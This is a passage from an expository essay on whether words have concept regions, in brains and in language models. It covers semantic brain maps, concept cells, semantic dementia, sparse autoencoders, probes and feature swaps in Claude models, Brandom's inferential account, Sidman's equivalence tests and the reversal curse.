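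Such a patch responds to a broad group of words, so it is not yet a *concept region* for DOG. Higher activity for words about animals doesn't distinguish dogs from horses. The numbers that describe the words are also based on which other words appear near them in text, so "urn" and "ashes" would be close together by this measure although they mean different things. Razran's salivation experiment had the same difficulty.

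The cognitive scientist Jon Gauthier raised a more basic objection. Huth and his colleagues wrote that areas of the brain *represent* information about groups of concepts because they could predict an area's activity from the words a person heard. But the length of a tree's shadow varies with the time of day, and the noise in a restaurant may vary with the number of eggs its kitchen has broken in the last hour. If such a relation were enough for representation, the shadow would represent the time and the noise would represent the eggs.

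Gauthier argued that a causal mechanism connecting a word to the brain's response isn't enough to make the response a representation, because a mechanism also connects the sun to a tree's shadow. The brain may be more interesting than a tree, but whether an area represents something shouldn't depend on who is interested in it. He thought a better answer might lie in how the rest of the system uses the activity. A shadow indicates the time only to someone who can read it. Similarly, Huth and his colleagues can read a listener's brain activity, but that activity represents something to the listener only if other parts of her brain use it.

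The objection is to the word "represent", not to the map. It applies equally to "kick" and to any region or network unit identified only by what activates it.

### Concept cells

Some single brain cells track a concept far more closely than any patch on Huth's map. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and others recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes deep in their temporal lobes so that surgeons could find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman and her written name. A photograph and a written name look almost nothing alike, so the cell must be responding to the person they both stand for.

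Researchers call these cells *concept cells*, and they fit the definition of a concept region very well. But they are less selective than the stories about them suggest. The researchers had time to show each patient only a few pictures, so nobody knows what else would have activated each cell. The cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, so it may track a set of associated people rather than one person.

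The location of these cells is also evidence against the idea that they contain the meaning of the name. Many of them are in or near the hippocampus, which is crucial for forming new memories of events. An operation in 1953 removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not form lasting memories of what happened to him, but he could still hold a conversation and knew what ordinary words meant. The cells may help people remember where they met someone without being needed for knowing who that person is.

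*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) describes recordings from cells in an area more closely involved in language, the left prefrontal cortex. The patients were awake during brain surgery and listening to speech. Some cells responded to words from a particular domain of meaning, and their responses depended on the sentence. They could respond differently to "sun" and "son", which sound the same, so they were not merely detecting sounds. Razran's results with "vase" similarly showed that the response was not merely to the sound of "urn".

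*Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus*, from October 2026, reports on three patients who had electrodes in a brain area between the areas that researchers associate with speech sounds and with meaning. Groups of cells there carried information about sounds and meanings at the same time, both in a listening task and in ordinary conversation. The nearest larger electrodes on the surface of the brain showed no detectable change in power. A coarser recording can evidently miss information about meaning that a region carries.

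A 2026 study in *Nature* found activity of this kind in patients who were probably not understanding speech in the ordinary sense. Katlowitz and colleagues played tones and podcasts to patients under general anaesthesia while recording from cells in the hippocampus. The cells' activity still carried information about the meanings and grammar of the words. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* presents this as a challenge to what scientists know about the role of consciousness. Technology Networks' *Unconscious brains can still process language* adds that the findings come from one type of anaesthesia and one brain region, and may not apply to sleep or coma.

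The recordings are consistent with two interpretations. Someone who thinks understanding can be unconscious may say that part of it continues under anaesthesia. Someone who, like Searle, ties meaning to consciousness can say that the cells track meanings without anybody understanding them, which would make even a very selective cell poor evidence of understanding.

### What damage adds to recordings

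In *semantic dementia*, the front parts of the temporal lobes gradually waste away. At first the patients speak fluently and grammatically, and remember recent events fairly well, but they lose the meanings of words. A patient may call a zebra a horse, and later just an animal. The loss extends beyond language. Patients have trouble matching an animal to the noise it makes, and may draw a duck from memory with four legs.

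This is almost the reverse of the patient who can name a hammer but not use it. The damage is far from the motor cortex, and it affects knowledge of animals, tools and people alike, whether the patient sees a picture, reads a name or hears a sound. In *Where do you know what you know?* (2007), Karalyn Patterson and others concluded that these parts of the temporal lobes act as a hub that connects what people know about a thing through their different senses and movements. Mahon and Caramazza's abstract core would need something like this hub.

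Early scanning studies of meaning often found little activity in the hub, at the front of the temporal lobes. Air-filled spaces in the skull nearby disturb the scanner's magnetic field and weaken the signal there. A scan can therefore miss an area that understanding depends on, as well as show activity in one that understanding may not need.

Evidence from brain damage is hard to interpret because disease isn't confined to the area a researcher is studying, and a patient can fail a test of meaning for several reasons. Ambrosini, Benavides-Varela and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, review studies of *semantic control*, the ability to retrieve the knowledge that suits the situation. Damage to the areas responsible makes it hard to use information that is weakly active or competes with other information. For example, someone asked to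 connect "bank" with "river" may be able to think only of money. A hint often helps, because the patient still has the knowledge. People with semantic dementia benefit much less from hints and tend to fail on the same items however the examiner tests them, which suggests that they have lost the knowledge.

Magnetic stimulation can test the conclusion in healthy people, without the complication of a spreading disease. Gorana Pobric and others found in 2007 that stimulating the front of the left temporal lobe slowed people's judgements about which words were similar in meaning, but not equally difficult judgements about numbers. In 2010 they compared this region with one in the parietal lobe that helps guide the hands. People were slower to name pictures of all kinds when the temporal region was stimulated, but slower to name only things people handle, such as tools, when the parietal region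 was stimulated. If that result is right, people use their knowledge of how to handle a hammer when they name one, though the patients with apraxia show that people can name one with very little of that knowledge.

A brain area can be necessary for understanding a word without containing any information about what the word means. Damage to the optic nerves can prevent someone from reading "dog", but the optic nerves don't contain the concept DOG. The case that the temporal lobes contain meaning is stronger, because patients with damage there also have trouble with pictures and sounds, and because they tend to confuse similar things. A patient who calls a zebra a horse has kept much of what the two animals have in common but lost what distinguishes them.

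## Concept features in artificial neural networks

Researchers can study an artificial network much more closely than a brain. They can record every activation on millions of inputs, change any activation and run the same input again.

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick thinks that debates about understanding in language models depend on this kind of work. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) distinguishes a system's performance from its competence, meaning the representations and processes behind what it does. A model might answer a question about dogs correctly because it has memorised the sentence, or have a good representation of dogs and still get the answer wrong because the wording is unusual. Pavlick concedes that requiring evidence about internal processes sets a higher standard than anyone applies to people, but she holds sceptics to it too, because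 until researchers know how a network works, they can't say whether its processing is like ours.

If a model failed every question about dogs, however the questions were worded, that would be good evidence that it had no concept of a dog. But most models answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, and then looking inside the model helps to tell whether it has the concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

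A single unit often responds to many unrelated things, so the concept DOG may not correspond to any one unit. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain the usual hypothesis about why in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The activations at one layer of a network form a list of numbers, which specifies a point in a space with one dimension per unit. On this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a *direction* in this space, and the further the point lies in the dog direction, the more prominent dogs are in the input. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the network can have more concepts than units, although the concepts interfere with each other somewhat. Under this arrangement, called *superposition*, one unit may take part in hundreds of concepts.

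A *feature* is a direction that tracks one property or concept. Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on the activations of the first. It approximates each list of activations as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

- x is the list of activations at one point in the network for one input.
- b is a fixed list of numbers that serves as a baseline.
- dᵢ is the direction of feature i, which is the same for every input.
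- fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this input. It is never negative, and for most features it is zero.
- Σ means that the autoencoder adds up the contributions of all the features, of which there may be millions.

Training reduces the difference between x and the sum and penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could just copy the activations, because it has many more features than the layer has units.

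In an invented example with two units and three features, the baseline b is (1, 0), and the directions are d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), d₂ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0, 1). A passage about a terrier produces the activations (4.1, 3.9). The autoencoder could match them exactly with f₂ = 3.1 and f₃ = 3.9, for a total strength of 7. It could also set f₁ to 5 and leave the others at zero, which gives (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4). This is slightly inaccurate, but it uses one feature and a total strength of 5. A large enough penalty produces the second solution.

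This procedure doesn't use labels such as "dog". A researcher labels the first feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. If the top passages are about a terrier, a kennel and a lost puppy, the researcher will probably label it "dog".

The label is a guess, and the feature itself may be partly a product of the method used to find it. Beckmann and Queloz mention evidence that some features are only statistical artefacts, and that autoencoders can split one concept into several features. In a related fault called absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower feature covers them. For example, a "dog" feature might not activate on "poodle" because poodles have a separate feature.

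### Reliable activation and rare subjects

Even a very reliable feature can be a poor guide to what a passage is about. Suppose, as another invented example, that a feature is active on 95 per cent of passages about dogs and 1 per cent of other passages, and that one passage in a thousand is about dogs. In 100,000 passages, the numbers would be:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
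| About dogs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| About something else | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All passages | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

When the feature is active, the passage is about dogs in only 95 of 1,094 cases, or about 8.7 per cent. The feature is active on just 1 per cent of passages about other things, but there are so many of those passages that they account for the remaining 999 cases. A researcher who tested the feature only on dog passages would miss these cases. They might be about wolves, leads or hot dogs, in which case "dog" is the wrong label.

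The feature might still be useful to the network. When it is active, the passage is 87 times more likely to be about dogs, and other features could help to rule out passages about hot dogs. The feature may also be more accurate when it is strongly active. If it were strongly active on 60 per cent of dog passages and 0.01 per cent of others, about 86 per cent of the passages that strongly activated it would be about dogs.

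In 2024 work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they checked how specific its responses were. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the feature was sometimes weakly active for similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks, but it reached its strongest activations only when the Golden Gate Bridge was in the input. This makes "bridge" and "famous landmark" less plausible as labels for the feature.

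### Probes and their controls

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property they have chosen in advance. For example, they might sort inputs into those about dogs and those about other things, then train the probe to distinguish the two groups using only the network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant (w · x + c), and classifies the input as "dog" if the total is positive. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, so a successful linear probe finds a candidate feature.

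However, a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a *control task* in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict these labels. A network is unlikely to represent arbitrary labels, so a probe that learns them has mostly memorised them. A flexible probe was hardly better than a linear one at identifying real parts of speech, but it was much better at predicting the arbitrary labels. Its success with parts of speech was therefore weaker evidence about the network than the linear probe's.

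A control was also useful in research on Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Kenneth Li and others trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any view of the board. It learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening move whose continuations the researchers had left out of the training data. Flexible probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, but linear probes did badly. Neel Nanda and others later found that linear probes worked almost perfectly if they classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This makes it much less likely that the flexible probes had computed the state of the board themselves instead of reading it from the activations.

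A further claim is that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so that the model contains something like a map of the board. As a control, Li and others trained probes on random mixtures of the moves, which contained nothing the model had learned, and still found a map, though it was weaker and more jumbled. Beckmann and Queloz found a clearer map with Nanda's probes, but they acknowledge that some of it may come from the probing method.

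### The same feature for words and pictures

A feature for DOG should respond to dogs in whatever form they appear. In 2021, Gabriel Goh, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI reported single units that came close to this in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider". The researchers compared such units to the concept cells in epilepsy patients.

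"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper label with the word "iPod" stuck on it. A person who reads the label thinks of an iPod but still sees an apple. In Langer's terms, the network treated the written word as a signal and not as a symbol. CLIP's training explains the mistake quite well, since pictures with "iPod" written in them probably often have captions about iPods. So a unit can respond to both an object and its name because the network has a concept of the object, or because it fails to distinguish the two.

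The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages, to pictures of it, and to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". A feature for eyes responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to computer code that draws eyes. The face and the code share almost nothing with the word "eye" except their subject, so this feature clearly does not just detect a word.

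Anthropic later studied whole processes as well as single features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to produce its answers. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) highlights their finding that the same prompt in three languages went through similar circuits. The languages therefore share some processing as well as individual features.

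### Raising and removing a feature

A feature could pass all these tests and still play no causal role, as the leg area might when someone reads "kick". Pavlick accepts that without evidence of such a role, a critic could dismiss concepts inside a network as a side effect. She cites several interventions in reply. In one from her laboratory, networks learned to give made-up names such as "dax" to patterns that differed in shape, layout and type of line. The experimenters could remove a network's information about shape without affecting its information about layout or type of line. In another experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine, and its predictions about his professional achievements changed to match.

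In the best-known intervention, Templeton and colleagues *steered* Claude 3 Sonnet by holding its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model usually replied that it had no physical form when asked about it, but with the feature raised it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". It also brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a causal lever that the model uses to produce its output. The experiment shows that the feature can drive the output. But the feature never reaches ten times its normal maximum by itself, so the result is weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary levels. A direction that merely made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely might also have produced much of the same output. A more demanding test would check whether changing the feature also changes output that follows from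 the concept but isn't its name.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on several Claude models. They found a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary without using a sparse autoencoder. They calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to say that word, immediately or later, and averaged this over a thousand texts. The direction for "spider" is therefore the one that, on average, increases the model's tendency to say "spider", so its label comes from the output, not from the inputs that activate it.

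In one test, researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

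Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly. This suggests that the model used the animal to find the number, instead of getting the answer "6" directly from an "ant" direction that already contained some of it.

A concept should also work in more than one kind of sentence. When the researchers exchanged the "France" direction for the "China" direction, the model answered different prompts with China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. In many of the failures, the original direction was only weakly active before the swap, so the model may have been using some other representation.

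Their experiment with Spanish passages is perhaps the best demonstration that activity and use can come apart. The model read a short passage in Spanish and then did one of four tasks:

| Task | Is "Spanish" active? | Effect of swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | The model says French |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
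| Continue the passage | Yes | The model continues in Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | The model still notices it |

The direction affected the answer only when the model had to name the language or work something out from it, although anyone who only recorded the activity would have concluded that it had the same effect in all four tasks. There were only eight passages, but the pattern was very consistent. It also suggests that the dispute about "kick" may not have a single answer, since the leg area could matter for some uses of the word and not for others.

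The model must still have had some information about Spanish when it continued the passage, so this information was probably also elsewhere in the activations. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of unspoken concepts by averaging activations, and split each into a part that their word directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that a network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats. If so, it is a mistake to look for a single concept region for DOG.

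Gurnee and colleagues compare their word directions to a "global workspace", a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers. Gurnee and colleagues revised their report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication. Gurnee and colleagues' method covers only concepts that a single item in the model's vocabulary can express, and they regard it as approximate.

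Other recent work looks for concepts that are harder to link to a particular word. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a finding that models distinguish between commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. Whether an event is possible usually depends on how the words combine, so detecting particular words would not be enough to make these distinctions.

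### Harding's conditions for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes tests that an activation must pass before researchers may call it a representation. Harding begins with an imagined case in which BERT, an early language model, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT can represent "waltzes" as a verb, and if that representation can be wrong.

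Harding proposes three conditions, each with a test:

1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict the property from them.
2. *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task. The experimenter reduces the information about the property and leaves other information unchanged, and the output should get worse.
3. *Misrepresentation.* An activation can be wrong about the property. The experimenter moves a mistaken activation towards the truth, and the output should improve. If the explanation of BERT's mistake is right, changing "waltzes" from verb to noun should make BERT accept the sentence.

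The difficult part is leaving other information unchanged. Suppose that BERT is used to predict whether "waves" or "wave" belongs in the sentence "The man with the children waves at us". An experimenter removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer rates "waves" as more likely. This could be because BERT was using that information, or because the removal also damaged its analysis of which noun goes with the verb. Harding proposes using further probes to check that the other properties have survived. Nobody can check every property, and she treats the condition as an ideal that real experiments approximate.

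By this standard, the Golden Gate Bridge experiment is rather crude, because holding one feature at ten times its maximum very probably disturbs many others. The spider experiment is better because it changes nothing outside the two directions it swaps, but those directions might also carry part of the information about some other property.

Some philosophers would drop the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets conditions on information and use very similar to Harding's, but argues that misrepresentation does not by itself explain a system's failures and so doesn't belong in a test for representation. A model could indeed represent "waltzes" correctly and still reject the sentence for some other reason, but Harding requires only that an activation *could* be wrong, as Dretske and Millikan would too.

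### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz go further than Harding and argue that some of these findings amount to a kind of understanding. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this for a photograph of the bridge and a description of it in another language.
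- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of facts that change.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule.

The Othello model is their main example of the second level. When researchers changed a disc from black to white in the model's internal record of the board, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it must have been using that record to choose moves. One move can change many squares of the record at once.

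For the third level, they use a small network that learned addition on a circle of the numbers 0 to 112, where 0 follows 112. On this circle, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training data. After much more training, it switched to a general method, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. It could then do sums it had never seen.

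Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about what this proves. Othello is a tiny, closed world, and even there the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game. They describe larger models as using a "motley mix" of good methods and shortcuts. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a Claude model used one pathway that led from the name to basketball and another that made any sport more likely after words such as "plays". Some models contain a circuit that handles the logic of an argument correctly, but they may still reject a valid argument because its premises are absurd. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it. People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them.

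Another problem is with the third level itself. A pocket calculator has a circuit that adds correctly by a general rule, and few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its rule from examples, while engineers built the calculator's rule into it. But then understanding would depend on how a circuit came about as well as on what it does, and a copy of the network assembled by hand would not understand addition. Philosophers who think that understanding requires experience, or contact with the world, will reject the starting assumption anyway.

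### Use and aboutness

An intervention can show that a network uses a state without showing what the state stands for. The swap from "spider" to "ant" is good evidence of use, because the answer changed to 6, the number of legs on an ant. But the "spider" state might stand for spiders, for the word "spider", or for a pattern in what people write near that word. People who write about ants often mention six legs, so a state that stood only for the word "ant" could also lead to the answer 6.

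Further swaps can eliminate some of the possibilities. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and found the English words "big" and "bigger" active before it answered. When they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". So the state doesn't just prepare the model to say one particular English word. But it could still be about a pattern the two languages share, rather than size.

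Even in a much simpler system, showing that a result depends on a number doesn't show what the number represents. Suppose a spreadsheet doubles the number in one cell, so that changing the cell from 8 to 6 changes the result from 16 to 12. The cell could contain the number of legs on an animal or the price of a sandwich, and the person using the spreadsheet knows which. The question for a network is whether anything besides the people who read its output determines what its features represent.

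One possible answer is that a state is about whatever it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on such a theory, probes are directly relevant to mental representation, and nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. But a state that carries information about dogs also carries information about the word "dog", and the theory doesn't make clear why the state should be about one and not the other. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the internal states of a model trained only on text could be about anything outside the text.

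## Using a word in reverse and in reasoning

When researchers replaced the concept "spider" with "ant" inside a language model, its answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the concept in a small inference. Some philosophers think that understanding a word consists in using it in inferences like this, and that even a reliable trained reaction to the word is only a first step.

### Brandom's parrot

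The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who builds on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, often introduces this view with a parrot. Wanderer, in *Parrots*, quotes him asking what the difference is between a parrot that says "Raawk, that's red" at red things and a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom supposes that the two are equally reliable, so more training for the parrot would not remove the difference. He calls what they share a *reliable differential responsive disposition*, which thermostats and land mines also have.

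The parrot doesn't know that a red thing is coloured, that a scarlet thing is red, or that a thing can't be red and green all over. It doesn't grasp the word's *inferential role*, which is what entitles someone to say "that's red", what follows from it and what it rules out. Many of these inferences depend on the meanings of ordinary words more than on formal logic. For example, if Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, then Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh, and someone who can't see this doesn't fully understand "west".

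Brandom explains that, for Sellars's purposes, the difference between a sentient animal and a device that merely responds is not essential to knowledge. The parrot may see red as vividly as anyone and still have no concept of it. Searle would presumably consider the difference essential.

Some real parrots may understand more than Brandom's. Alex, an African grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, could name either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on the question. He seems to have had some grasp of the fact that red is a colour. Because he had more than the bare response, he isn't a counterexample to Brandom's view, but his case raises the question of how many inferences a concept requires. A child who thinks whales are fish surely has some concept of a whale.

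A more serious objection is that inference without contact with the world is not enough for understanding. Someone could get every inference between "red", "scarlet" and "coloured" right without ever having seen a colour, much as one can reason correctly about blickets and daxes. Learning more inferences would only connect the words to more words. The inferential account fits "and" quite well, but it fits "xylophone" less well, because there is more to know about that word than which inferences are good.

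Brandom replies that a word's role includes the circumstances in which people apply it without inferring anything, and the actions it gives them reason to perform. Seeing a ripe tomato entitles someone to say "that's red", and a red traffic light is a reason to brake. He rejects hyperinferentialism, his name for the more extreme view that inferences between sentences are enough to determine the content of every concept.

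This answers the objection, but only by putting the parrot's response back into the concept of red. A person needs the response *and* the inferences. It also means that a language model trained only on text could have nearly the whole role of "prime number" but at most part of the role of "red". (Whether such a part could be enough for meaning is a question for the symbol grounding problem.)

### Sidman's equivalence tests

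Most animals can't put an inference into words, but an experimenter can test whether an animal goes beyond its training in one simple respect. The experimenter teaches it to go from a name to a thing, then tests whether it can go from the thing to the name. The American psychologist Murray Sidman built a set of tests on this idea.

In the usual procedure, the learner sees or hears a sample and chooses the item that goes with it from several others. *Spontaneous establishing of cross-modal stimulus equivalence in a beluga whale* defines the tests for a learner that has been trained to match A to B and B to C. Suppose that A is the spoken word "dog", B is a picture of a dog and C is the written word:

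| | Relation | What the learner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A→B | Hear "dog" and choose the picture |
| Training | B→C | See the picture and choose the written word |
| Symmetry test | B→A (and C→B) | See the picture and choose the spoken word |
| Transitivity test | A→C | Hear "dog" and choose the written word |
| Equivalence test | C→A | See the written word and choose the spoken word |

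*Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* explains that the experimenter doesn't reward choices in the tests because rewards would teach the relations the tests are meant to detect.

*Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?* gives the numbers for Sidman's first participant, a young man with intellectual disabilities. Once he could match 20 spoken words both to pictures and to written words, he could also match the pictures to the written words and the written words to the pictures. He had learned 40 relations and gained another 40 without being taught. These untaught matches were a kind of simple reading comprehension.

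Ordinary conditioning does not predict this, because the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not strengthen a link from the outcome back to the cue. A dog that has learned that food follows a metronome has no reason to expect a metronome when it gets food. Training A→B should therefore leave B→A at zero. Success at A→C is less surprising, because A could bring B to mind, and B could then bring C. Rats do something similar in sensory preconditioning. C→A requires the learner to reverse both links, so an animal that can't reverse one should fail this test too.

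*Emotional Faces in Symbolic Relations* describes Sidman's proposal that such untaught relations are the basis of symbolic meaning. They can't fully explain it, because reference runs in only one direction, and dogs don't refer to the word "dog". In an example from *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes*, the words "Do not pass!", a red light and a road sign can all belong to one class for a pedestrian, even though the light is not the name of the sign. The tests measure whether a learner can get from each item to the others.

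Reversing a relation is also often a mistake. The fact that every dog is an animal doesn't imply that every animal is a dog, and thunder follows lightning but doesn't predict more of it. Someone who understands words has to know which relations can be reversed, and Sidman's tests use only relations that can.

### People, monkeys and a sea lion

People pass these tests easily, though for a long time the evidence was weaker than it seemed. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) reports that nearly all earlier demonstrations had either accidentally trained the reversed pairs or shown both items at the same time. People still reversed what they had learned in one experiment that gave no rewards for reversed pairs, and in another that also put a one-second delay between the sample and the choices.

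Animals that learn to match one item to another mostly don't apply the match in reverse. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, describe an experiment in which 20 baboons learned two pairs of shapes to over 80 per cent accuracy. When the order was reversed, they chose correctly 54 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They relearned the reversed pairs slightly faster than mismatched ones, so perhaps they retained some trace of the relation. Even Ai, a chimpanzee famous for learning numerals and signs for colours and objects, at first needed separate training in each direction.

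The best-known exception is a California sea lion called Rio. In 1993, Ronald Schusterman and David Kastak reported that she had learned 30 sets of three shapes as A→B and B→C. They used 12 of the sets to train her on the other relations, and she then passed the equivalence test with the remaining 18. Researchers have reported a similar result for a beluga whale. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that such animals may reverse new pairs only because they have had so much training with pairs that go both ways. That may be right, but children also get a lot of practice going from things to names and back, so it isn't obviously a point against Rio.

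An animal might also know the reversed pair but fail to show it because it is confused or not very interested. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues therefore used a brain scanner to look for surprise. In their first experiment, 31 people and two macaques learned four pairs, each consisting of a picture of an object and an invented spoken word. Two pairs always began with the picture and two with the word. After three days of short training sessions, 70 per cent of the trials in the scanner were familiar pairs in the familiar order. Three other kinds of trial made up 10 per cent each: the familiar order with the wrong partner, the reversed order with the right partner, and the reversed order with the wrong partner.

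In people, a wrong partner produced extra activity across a wide network on both sides of the brain, including language areas, whether the pair appeared in the learned order or in reverse. The monkeys showed no effect until after two more weeks of training, with about 960 presentations of each pair. A wrong partner then produced extra activity, mainly in visual areas, but only in the learned order.

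Monkeys may be bad at remembering spoken words, so the second experiment used abstract shapes instead and made some of the pictures predict a larger reward. This time three macaques learned the pairs in the first three days, but their surprise again did not extend to the reversed order. People were surprised in both orders, though less strongly than with spoken words.

The result for people is open to the same doubt as the result for the dogs that saw the wrong toy. Someone who learned a pair with the toy first, and now sees the toy after the wrong word, may remember the right word and notice the mismatch without having reversed the link. A person who has to choose A from a list could do much the same by asking what each option leads to. But the monkeys had also learned the link in one direction, and they showed no surprise on reversed trials. The species therefore still differ, possibly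 in how readily they compare what they see with what came just before.

For people, everyday speech is better evidence than brain scans, since a child who has learned to point at the dog on hearing the word can usually also say "dog" when one appears, without a list to choose from. The comparison with monkeys is weaker because van Kerkoerle and colleagues tested only four monkeys, and adult humans have had a lifetime of practice with symbols. But the same laboratory found surprise in both directions in infants of four to five months, who can't have had much practice. A baby can therefore pass the test before it can speak, which fits the researchers' view that reversibility is necessary but not sufficient for symbols.

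### The reversal curse

Language models turned out to have a similar problem. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on sentences about people who don't exist, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always in the same order. They then asked about it in both orders. The largest model was a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020:

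| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

On the reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Adding other invented people to the training data, with their facts stated in both orders, did not help either, although these examples could have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed.

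Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 resulting pairs, it named the child only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing personal information. But older models without such training showed the same gap.

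If "A is B" is in the prompt, a model can answer the reversed question perfectly well, so the models can do the logic. The failure concerns facts stored during training, which a model seems to recall only in the order in which they were written.

The cause seems to be that these models learn to predict each piece of text from what comes before it, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. "A is B" therefore trains the model to produce B after A, but does not directly train it to produce A after B. A conditioned link doesn't reverse for a very similar reason.

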